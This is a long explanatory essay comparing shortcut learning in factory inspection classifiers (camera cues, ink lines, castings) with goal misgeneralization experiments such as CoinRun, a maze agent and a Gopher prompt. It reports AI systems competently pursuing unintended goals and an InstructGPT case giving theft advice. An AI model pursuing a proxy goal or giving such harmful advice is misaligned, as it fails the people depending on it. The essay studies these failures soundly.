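# Shortcut learning in industrial visual inspection as evidence of goal misgeneralization

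## How learned visual inspection works and what a shortcut is

Visual inspection is the stage of manufacturing where an inspector looks at a part and decides whether it is fit to ship. In many plants, people still do this by eye. Others use learned models, which are programs, now mostly neural networks, that engineers fit to example images instead of writing rules for what a scratch or a crack looks like. Research on these models has grown quickly. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that yearly publications rose by nearly 380% between 2019 and 2023.

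A learned model can classify a part correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose that most of the defective parts in its training images happened to be photographed by one of two cameras. A model that sorts images by camera will score well without detecting defects, but it will miss defective parts photographed by the other camera. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

### From the camera to the verdict

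*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station that Bosch runs in India to check the needles of automotive fuel injectors in series production. A motor-driven fixture holds each needle under an LED bar light and turns it in steps of 20 degrees. At each of 18 positions, one camera photographs the seat, the region that contains the sealing line, and another photographs the shaft, which gives 36 images per needle.

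Software then prepares the images for two neural networks, for example by shrinking each shaft image to 224 by 224 pixels and normalising the pixel values. One network outlines suspected defects in the seat images and gives each a category and a confidence score. The other sorts every shaft image into "rotation OK" or "rotation bad", the label for a needle that is bent or out of line.

Someone has to choose the score above which a suspected defect counts. At Bosch, a suspected seat defect needs a confidence of at least 0.50. Ten fixed rules, which the engineers took from the plant's existing quality standards, then determine which defects matter. Marks no larger than 8 by 8 pixels don't count, and the size limit is stricter near the sealing line than elsewhere on the lower seat. A needle also fails if three or more of its shaft images are classified as bad. On 380 needles not used in training,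 the networks alone flagged all 104 bad needles but also 159 of the 276 good ones. With the rules, the station still caught all 104 bad needles and rejected 30 good ones.

*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that arranges the steps differently. It is being developed to inspect the print on Philips electric shavers. The software first isolates the shaver's chassis in the image so that variation in the background cannot affect the later stages. A model then scores how unusual the chassis looks. Units that score below a threshold pass. The rest go to a second model that classifies the defect, and then to a person if that model is too uncertain. The team has tested some of the components but not yet the whole system.

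Everything upstream of the model affects the pixels it receives, including the lens, the angle of the lamp, the way the fixture grips the part, and the resizing of the image. A network can learn from these effects during training, even though they have nothing to do with the condition of the part.

### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Inspection models come in two main types. A supervised classifier trains on images that people have labelled good or defective, and learns whatever separates the two groups. An anomaly detector trains mainly on good parts and scores how far a new part departs from them. PatchCore, a widely used detector, stores numerical descriptions of patches from good images in a memory bank and compares each new image with them. The detector in the Philips system uses two networks. A "student" network is trained, on good parts only, to reproduce the outputs of a fixed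 "teacher" network. Their outputs therefore differ where an image contains something unfamiliar, and the size of the difference contributes to the anomaly score.

Many papers call anomaly detectors "unsupervised". In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel and the car-parts supplier Valeo, prefer "one-class" because somebody still has to certify the training parts as good.

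The argument for using an anomaly detector is that defects are rare and, in principle, the detector needs no examples of them. A factory tunes its process to make good parts, so it is slow to accumulate bad ones. Bosch's collection of 7,933 shaft images held only 454 defective ones, and one of the eight seat defects had just 27 images. The Philips team had 50 real defective images, spread over three kinds of defect, from which to generate synthetic ones. New kinds of defect also turn up, and a classifier has no examples of those. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026) lists the failure to detect unseen types as one of the main weaknesses of supervised methods.

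However, it usually cannot classify the defects it finds. This matters on a production line because, as Sapoutzoglou and colleagues point out, a misaligned printing jig and a dusty stencil produce different defects and need different repairs. The Philips system has two stages for this reason.

MVTec AD 2, a benchmark for anomaly detectors from the software company MVTec, has more than 8,000 images in eight inspection scenarios. Developers train and validate their detectors on defect-free images alone, then test them on images of both good and defective parts, which may be lit differently from the training images.

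### Counting the errors

Suppose a batch of 20 parts contains 4 defective ones, and a model flags three of the defective parts and two good ones. Its miss rate, the share of defective parts that it passes as good, is 1 in 4, or 25%. Many papers instead report the complement, recall, which is 75% here. Its false alarm rate, the share of good parts that it rejects, is 2 in 16, or 12.5%. The F1 score combines both kinds of error into one number between 0 and 1. It is the number of correct flags divided by the sum of correct flags and half the errors, which here is 3 / (3 + 1.5), or 0.67.

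These figures all depend on the threshold. Lowering it means fewer misses and more false alarms. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, measures how well the scores separate defective parts from good ones without relying on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The batch of 20 contains 4 × 16 = 64 pairs of one defective and one good part. Suppose two defective parts have the highest scores, one good part outscores the third defective part, and four good parts outscore the fourth. The defective part then has the higher score in 16 + 16 + 15 + 12 = 59 of the 64 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.92. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

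Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is easy to understand, but Alzarooni and colleagues warn that it can mislead when a dataset has few defects. A model that passed every part would be 94.3% accurate on Bosch's shaft images.

AUROC also treats a miss and a false alarm alike. In a factory, a false alarm wastes a good part or an inspector's time, while a miss can put a faulty part into a car. Baitieva and colleagues therefore also report a measure that some manufacturers use, which is the share of good parts a model passes when its threshold is set to miss 2% of defective parts. Although PatchCore had an AUROC of 88.0 out of 100 on VAD, a dataset with more than 20 kinds of real production defect, it passed only 16.5% of the good parts at that threshold. People would have had to recheck more than four good parts in five. The two measures can also rank models in opposite order.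 DevNet, a supervised detector given 1,000 defective images for training, had a higher AUROC (89.0) than PatchCore but passed fewer good parts (12.5%).

Bosch's inspection missed none of the 104 bad needles, but a sample that small is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of almost 3%.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

These measures all compare the model's verdicts with the labels. They don't measure how the model reached those verdicts, so a model can score well by using a shortcut.

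The intended feature is the one that inspection is meant to judge, such as a crack or a faulty weld. A cue is some other feature of the image that happens to predict the label. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that supplied the training images and the distribution the model is used on. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue, performs about as well as the intended rule on the training distribution, and does much worse in use because the cue no longer predicts the label there. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) expresses the similar training performance as L_in(θ_s) ≈ L_in(θ*), where L_in is the average error on the training distribution, θ_s is the shortcut and θ* is the desired solution. It adds that θ_s generalises very poorly to a different distribution.

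"Shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans effect" have nearly the same meaning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is in the data, from a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. The paper also separates correlations that hold in the world, such as waterbirds mostly appearing in front of water, from those created by data collection. An inspection dataset can contain either kind, but a cue from the camera or the fixture clearly comes from data collection.

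The other name comes from Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Pfungst (1911) showed in *Clever Hans* that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner and could answer only when it saw someone who knew the answer.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists several research communities that study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members.

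### An invented example: the ink line

The numbers in this example are made up, but real cases like it exist. A manufacturer photographs 1,000 metal parts, 100 of them cracked, to train a classifier. Before the photographs were taken, inspectors checked the parts by hand and drew an ink line beside the crack on 98 of the 100 cracked parts. They forgot to mark the other two, and no good part has a line.

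Consider the rule "line means defective". It gets 998 of the 1,000 parts right. Now put it on the production line, where nobody has drawn on anything, and keep the share of cracked parts at one in ten. The rule finds no lines and passes everything. Compare it with an honest but imperfect rule that looks for the crack itself, misses 5 cracked parts in 100 and raises 10 false alarms among the 900 good parts:

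| Rule and setting | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ink line, training collection | 99.8% | 2% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Ink line, production | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Crack, either setting | 98.5% | 5% | 1.1% | 0.93 |

In the training collection, 900 of the 902 parts without a line are good (99.8%). In production, 90% of parts without a line are good, which is the same as the share of good parts overall, so the absence of a line no longer helps identify good parts. Yet an accuracy of 90% might not alarm anyone who looked only at that figure.

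On the training collection, the shortcut also scores better than the intended rule on every measure in the table. Training rewards agreement with the labels, regardless of the reason behind them, so a model will tend to rely on a thick dark line that is nearly always right rather than a hairline crack that is hard to see. Steinmann and colleagues say more generally that models lean towards shortcuts when the cue is simpler or less noisy than the intended feature.

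### Why a held-out test does not help

The standard safeguard is a held-out test, which uses images that engineers collect in the same way as the training images but keep out of training. Bosch's engineers, for instance, split their images at random into 80% for training, 10% for choosing among versions of the model and 10% for the final test, with no needle in more than one group. The test exposes a model that has only memorised its training images, because memorised answers don't help with new ones.

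A shortcut passes the same test because the cue is in the test images too. Suppose the test set contains 200 of the invented parts, 20 of them cracked. In about 64% of random splits, both cracked parts without ink are among the other 800, and the ink rule then scores 100%. A larger collection from the same inspectors would not change much, since 98% of its cracked parts would still have an ink line.

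Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated shortcut learning in a network trained on simple pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. They note that at least three rules fit the original pictures (go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller) and that no test on pictures of the same kind can show which rule a network has learned.

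Delzer and Bender point out that validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so the score stays high throughout development and overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. An engineer who picks the version with the best validation score may be picking the shortcut, as anyone choosing from the table above would. There is no particular reason to suspect that Bosch's shaft classifier relies on a shortcut, but its 99.62% accuracy on held-out images could not have ruled that out.

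In production, the ink-line model would still find ink as reliably as before, but it would be useless for finding cracks. Alignment researchers use the term goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its abilities under a distribution shift but behaves as if it were pursuing an objective other than the intended one. The question is whether the factory cases are examples of this or only look like it.

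## Goal misgeneralization and its laboratory examples

The term "goal misgeneralization" comes from research on reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a game or simulation and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that it collects more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in a new setting but used them to pursue the wrong goal. An earlier version of the paper called this problem "objective robustness failure", and Langosco and colleagues took the new name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). They trace public discussion of the problem back to at least 2016.

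### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning agents. Designers train an agent on a reward R, the intended objective, and then some aspect of the environment changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward "because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", R′, which they call the behavioural objective.

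To decide when behaviour counts as aimed at a goal, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes through the new environment. Either the path came from something pursuing a reward, or it came from a "device", which is a table of responses with no goal behind it. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

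The first sum runs over possible rewards R, multiplying the chance that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ by η_agt(R), the prior weight of R. The second sum does the same for devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes there.

They checked the formula on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that ran straight to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route got 0.0674. The researchers generated these paths from fixed recipes instead of training an agent, so the check shows only that the formula separates clear cases. They concede that the calculations soon become intractable in larger environments. For their trained agents, they proposed a behavioural objective that fitted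 the behaviour they observed.

Shah and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, drop the restriction to reinforcement learning. They say that a model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as doing some task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting:

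- the model's capabilities include those that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The model need not represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue one. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

Shah and colleagues' first condition has no counterpart in Langosco and colleagues' definition. An agent might run to the end of every level of a game, past a coin on a ledge that it never learned to reach. Langosco and colleagues' definition can cover this agent because it is goal-directed and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure because the agent could not have collected the coin. Their definition is much broader in other respects. They list some image classifiers as cases, whereas Langosco and colleagues warn that goals and capabilities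 are hard to tell apart in supervised learning.

### Capability failures and wrong rewards

In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the same agent fails in both ways. It moves around a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it.

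When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and repeatedly lost reward. It did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though its observations included its past reward. Alignment researchers care about the distinction because an agent that has lost its abilities mostly causes accidents, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that does nothing.

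Langosco and colleagues use a change of image contrast as their own example of a capability failure, in the slides for their conference talk.

Goal misgeneralization differs from a wrongly specified reward. The designers rewarded the agent only for correct visits. Training also included a side task of predicting the partner's position, but no reward for following the partner. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, following the anti-expert would have earned a high score, and the fault would have been in the reward. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that unwanted behaviour scores well on the training reward when that reward is wrong, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on it.

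It can be hard to tell whether a real failure comes from goal misgeneralization or from wrong feedback. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This could be goal misgeneralization if the people rating its answers saw almost no harmful requests, because "give an informative answer" would then have fitted nearly everything they approved of. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answers, in which case the feedback was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. Settling it would require a record of which answers the raters preferred for harmful requests.

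### CoinRun

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to collect a single coin at the far right. Software generates the levels, so researchers can create as many new ones as they want.

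However, the coin is also at the far right in the new levels, so "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour throughout. "Go right" is a rival rule, meaning a rule other than the intended one that explains the agent's behaviour equally well on the training data. Although the benchmark was built to test generalization, its results could not show which rule the agent had learned, for the same reason that a held-out test does not expose a shortcut.

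Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only source of reward was a coin, always placed next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues report that this behaviour was consistent across ten training runs, each with a different random seed.

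Langosco and colleagues plotted their failure rates without stating them in the text. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and gave figures. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This was little better than the 55.50% achieved by a program that only moved right, choosing at random whether to jump, because a coin along the route is easy to hit by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the 3.63 percentage point difference comes from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they show the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. They also note that their score is quite different from the one plotted by Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

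Shah and colleagues ran a more direct check. They trained an agent with a different algorithm, again with the coin at the end, and then made the coin invisible during the test. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that the agent had been hitting the coin by chance. The website for *Goal Misgeneralization* describes its CoinRun videos as "cherry-picked", but the averages come from 1,000 episodes for each of ten training runs. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

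Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and rarer still when they did so in more levels. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and it went on to collect the coin wherever it was.

Armstrong and colleagues corrected the behaviour after the original training. Their software compared the old levels with 50 new ones, for which it received no reward information, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin. A person then needs to make only a single choice between them. With the coin reward selected and another 100,000 steps of training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Without that choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards collected it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary,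 which makes the result hard to check. Still, 100,000 steps is tiny next to the original 200 million, which suggests that the agent already had most of the skills it needed to fetch a moved coin, as Shah and colleagues' capability condition requires.

The wrong goal that the agents had learned is less obvious. Every training level ended at a wall, so "go to the wall" fits the training data as well as "go right" does. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back, but the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had learned to assign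 high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to go right, and neither had learned the intended goal of reaching the coin. Moving the coin had ruled out that goal, but distinguishing "go to the wall" from "go right" took a separate experiment.

### A maze and a language model

In CoinRun, the agent could have learned to pursue either a position or an object. Langosco and colleagues ran another experiment in which the alternatives were two visual features, colour and shape. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, excluding those where the only way to the gem led through the line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by colour.

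Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. Finding yellow things and finding diagonal lines had earned the same reward in training, so Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the agent was supposed to collect lines. There was no such doubt about the coin, because collecting it was the game's stated purpose.

Shah and colleagues also give an example that involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues. In each, a person asked a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for both values before answering. The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

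When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher correctly asked for the missing values. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a question. In one dialogue about the expression 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was, and after the person replied "6" it gave the answer 8. According to the prompt's opening lines, the computer provides the value when it knows all the variables, so the instructions covered this case even though none of the ten examples did.

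Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. This is a very loose use of the word "goal". All ten examples began with a question, so "copy the pattern of the examples" describes the same behaviour just as well. Their definition allows several goals to be consistent with the same behaviour, but as a result, calling something a goal adds little to a description of what the model did.

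### What the researchers built in

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new setting, and there must be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not afterwards. Even when both conditions hold, an agent might learn the intended goal, although the researchers expect it to learn a proxy instead when the proxy is simpler or brings more frequent rewards.

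The experiments meet both conditions by design. The game software supplies the variety. CoinRun already had the coin at the far right, so Langosco and colleagues only needed to build test levels with the coin elsewhere. For the maze with the yellow line, they chose the training object and the two test objects. They knew which features they would separate before they trained any agents.

This makes the results easy to interpret. The reward was correct throughout and the agents stayed competent, so neither a bad reward nor a lack of skill explains the failures. But experiments set up to produce a failure can't show how common it is, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their own examples. They class only two as found "in the wild", meaning that nobody designed the system to display the problem: the agent that follows its partner, and InstructGPT, the case they leave open.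 Even the first was found only because somebody put an anti-expert into the simulation.

### Refinements in 2025 and 2026

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the share of counterexamples needed in training varies a great deal, and proved why a small share can fail. The 2% result in CoinRun therefore doesn't show that a few counterexamples are always enough.

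A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Return is total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

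Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and consider a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In training it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is within α of the best. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it can end with any policy within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it may end with this one. In deployment, however, such a policy can lose more than C on a share β of levels, and so more than βC on average. If α is 1%, for example, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If every level in deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.5, it loses more than half of the maximum return there. The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy.

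To test this in practice, they built three small grid worlds and varied α from 0.001% to 10%. In one, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. The share required was about the same in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, but only 1% in a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

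As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that keep returning to levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible return, instead of drawing levels from a fixed mix. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so those levels come up more often in training. The researchers proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization under any shift within the available levels. Existing versions usually beat ordinary training, but they still failed in some cases where distinguishing levels were very rare. These methods also need a correct reward on those levels, so someone has to be able to specify the right behaviour.

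Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether it makes sense to attribute a goal to such agents. Most earlier experiments inferred a goal from behaviour in one kind of test. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

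If an agent has stable preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices. The researchers modelled the probability that an agent prefers object A to object B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Nothing in training had rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. This consistency is better evidence for unintended goals than one striking failure, although each agent came from a single training run and all of them used the same kind of network.

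The agents mostly generalized by shape rather than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. The two studies used different objects and training set-ups, so the preference found in one does not reliably predict the preference in the other. Training history also had an effect, as agents that had learned to reach one object and then trained on another kept a preference for features of the first, even when the second lacked them.

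## Classifiers that learned the camera, ink lines or the wrong region

Engineers on an industrial project, unlike the researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun, rarely know in advance what their model might use instead of the defect. They have a set of images and a classifier that scores well, and someone has to suspect a cue before anyone can test for it. Published cases differ a lot in how thoroughly the cue was tested. In one, researchers recreated the fault under controlled conditions and measured it, while in another the only evidence is a single image.

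### Shampoo bottles and phone cameras

Researchers at Durham University and Procter & Gamble worked on a classifier to tell two manufacturers' shampoo bottles apart. The manufacturers used different industrial printers for the batch code on the underside, so the printing differed slightly, whatever characters the code contained. Even trained experts find the difference hard to see.

Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, report that the project ran into severe bias because the photographs of the two manufacturers' bottles came from different cameras. No camera had photographed both kinds, so a network could get every training image right by recognising the camera, without learning anything about the printing. They give no scores for the original images, and they don't explain how the team noticed the problem or whether anyone had put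 the classifier to use.

Instead, they collected a new dataset in which they could switch the fault on and off. It has 3,090 photographs of bottle undersides, cropped around the batch code and taken with five phones (iPhone, Huawei, Samsung, Redmi and Vivo). Four people each took the same number of photographs of each manufacturer's bottles with each phone, all in one room under controlled lighting. In the full dataset, then, the phone gives no information about the manufacturer. The researchers set aside a random 10% of the images for testing and made three training sets from the rest:

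- Balanced contains photographs of both manufacturers' bottles from all five phones.
- Partial contains photographs of both manufacturers' bottles, but only from the iPhone and the Samsung.
- Disjoint contains iPhone and Samsung photographs of manufacturer 1's bottles, and Huawei and Redmi photographs of manufacturer 2's.

The test set always covered all five phones and both manufacturers. Jackson and colleagues trained five standard networks on each training set and averaged the results of four runs. Separately, they trained each network to identify the phone that took each picture.

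| Network | Balanced | Partial | Disjoint | Naming the phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet34 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.505 | 0.999 |
| ResNet101 | 0.969 | 0.921 | 0.505 | 0.913 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.973 | 0.940 | 0.518 | 0.998 |
| AlexNet | 0.929 | 0.893 | 0.573 | 0.945 |
| VGG16 | 0.979 | 0.945 | 0.556 | 0.974 |

The paper's text reports a drop of around 30% from Balanced to Disjoint, but these accuracies fall by 36 to 47 percentage points.

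A shortage of images can't explain the difference between training on Partial and training on Disjoint, because each uses four of the ten combinations of phone and manufacturer and has roughly 1,100 training images. Disjoint even covers more phones. Unfamiliar phones don't explain the difference either, because ResNet34 trained on Partial also did well on photographs from the three phones missing from its training set.

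A model that reads only the camera has to score about 50% on this test. Let g(c) be the manufacturer that the model names whenever it recognises phone c. Its accuracy is then

Σ_c P(c) × P(manufacturer = g(c) | c)

where P(c) is the share of test photographs from phone c. Each phone photographed the two manufacturers equally often, so the second factor is ½ whichever answer the model gives, and the whole sum is ½. If the test set had 100 iPhone photographs, for example, the model would answer "manufacturer 1" for all of them and be right about 50. On Vivo photographs, which Disjoint lacks, it would also be right about half the time, as long as its answers didn't depend on the printing. The real test set is a random tenth of the images, so its balance is only approximate.

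However, a model that had learned nothing would also score about 50%. The pattern of errors for each phone distinguishes the two. ResNet34 trained on Disjoint classified every iPhone and Samsung photograph in the test set as "manufacturer 1", and almost every Huawei and Redmi photograph as "manufacturer 2". Its predictions were mixed only for the Vivo photographs, and 54% of those were correct. A guessing model would have given mixed predictions for all five phones, but this network was sorting photographs by phone almost perfectly.

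Jackson and colleagues don't report a test on new images in which phone and manufacturer are linked as they are in Disjoint. Since ResNet34 could identify the phone with 99.9% accuracy, it would probably have scored close to 100% on such a test. An engineer would then have had no reason to prefer the model trained on Balanced, which scored 97.4%.

ResNet34 also learned to recognise phones faster than it learned to recognise manufacturers. This fits Steinmann and colleagues' point that models lean towards the simpler cue. But nobody could have predicted it by looking at the photographs, since both tasks depend on details that people can barely see.

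### What gave the camera away

Phones correct colours differently, so colour was an obvious possible cue. Jackson and colleagues randomly varied the hue, saturation, contrast and brightness of the training images, which removes any consistent difference in overall colour. Three of the five networks still identified the phone in more than 99% of test images, while AlexNet fell to 76.8% and VGG16 to 88.3%. These two networks shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels, whereas the others receive the full 1,024 by 1,024, so colour seems to help when less fine detail is available. Many engineers vary colours at random during training to make a model more robust, but here that would not have removed the cue.

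Lens distortion could also have revealed which phone took a photograph, because lenses bend images in slightly different ways, which would shift the dots of the batch code. The researchers converted the photographs to pure black and white, which left little except the dots. Accuracy at naming the phone fell to between 18.6% and 38.4%, where guessing gives 20%, and they concluded that lens distortion was largely ruled out. But the networks could hardly identify the manufacturer from these images either (48.9% to 61.6%), so they may have been unable to learn from them, which weakens the inference. For the same reason, the conversion is not a useful way to stop networks from learning the camera.

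A different experiment gives better evidence against lens distortion as the explanation. The researchers trained networks on random squares of 32 by 32 pixels, about a thousandth of the image and too small to show much distortion. The networks still identified the phone in 66.5% to 94.8% of cases, and on average the square's position in the photograph made no difference.

Forensic analysts trace photographs to a camera through sensor noise, a pattern that arises because some pixels respond to light slightly more strongly than others. The pattern differs across the sensor, so a network that had learned it from the left half of each image should fail on the right half. Networks trained on left halves correctly identified the phone in 81.8% to 99.9% of right halves, so sensor noise is unlikely to be the main cue.

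Jackson and colleagues also looked for tiny pixel changes that would switch a network's classification from manufacturer 2 to manufacturer 1. For ResNet34 trained on Balanced, the changes clustered around the batch code and other visible features such as the plastic seam. When ResNet34 was trained on Disjoint, the changes formed pink and green bands in flat, empty areas and a rainbow-like strip along the top, whatever the photograph showed. This is evidence against colour fringing by the lens as the explanation, because fringing would appear at the edges of objects.

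The remaining explanation is the processing that each phone applies to its pictures, such as sharpening and compression. The researchers reached this explanation by elimination and don't consider it conclusive, since they didn't fully know how the phones work. If it is right, the cue was a faint texture spread over the whole photograph. Nobody would spot that by looking through the images, but anyone with a record of which phone took each picture could have found the correlation quickly.

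### Castings from two moulds

In the second industrial case, the cue was on the part itself. Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, examined a classifier for metal castings from a quality-control project with the company Deevio. The dataset had 139 images of good parts and 141 of defective ones, showing the front and the back. Most of the defects were pinholes, small pores that can weaken the metal. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the test set.

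The researchers, most of them at RWTH Aachen University, wanted to know what the classifier had learned. Their method, SPACE, builds on heatmaps. A heatmap is an image that marks the regions an explanation method credits with a model's decision. SPACE uses a popular method called Grad-CAM, which starts from the network's last convolutional layer. That layer produces a set of coarse grids A^k, each of which records where in the image the network responded to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the score y for a given class, such as "defective", would rise if the values in the grid rose. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

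a_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

L = max(0, Σ_k a_k A^k)

Z is the number of cells in a grid. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, L is the heatmap.

A heatmap explains one verdict on one image. SPACE looks for visual elements that matter to the classifier across a whole class of images, which the paper calls concepts. It has five steps:

1. **Cut out patches.** The software divides each image of a defective part into squares and computes its heatmap. It scores each square by the average importance of those pixels that have any, and keeps the top 10%. For the castings, the researchers tried squares 100 pixels wide and squares 50 pixels wide.
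2. **Tile them.** It repeats each square across and down until the copies fill an image of the original size, so that a pinhole stays as small as it was.
3. **Group them.** It feeds the tiled images to the classifier, records the activity in a layer near the output, compresses each record to 30 numbers and groups similar ones. Each group is a candidate concept.
4. **Build a comparison.** It cuts random squares from images of the other class, here the good parts, and tiles them in the same way.
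5. **Test each concept.** It finds the direction v that separates a concept's activity from that of the random squares. It then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the classifier's score for "defective".

The check in the last step uses a quantity called sensitivity. If f(x) is the activity that image x produces in the chosen layer, and h is the "defective" score as a function of that activity, then the sensitivity of x to the concept is

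S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

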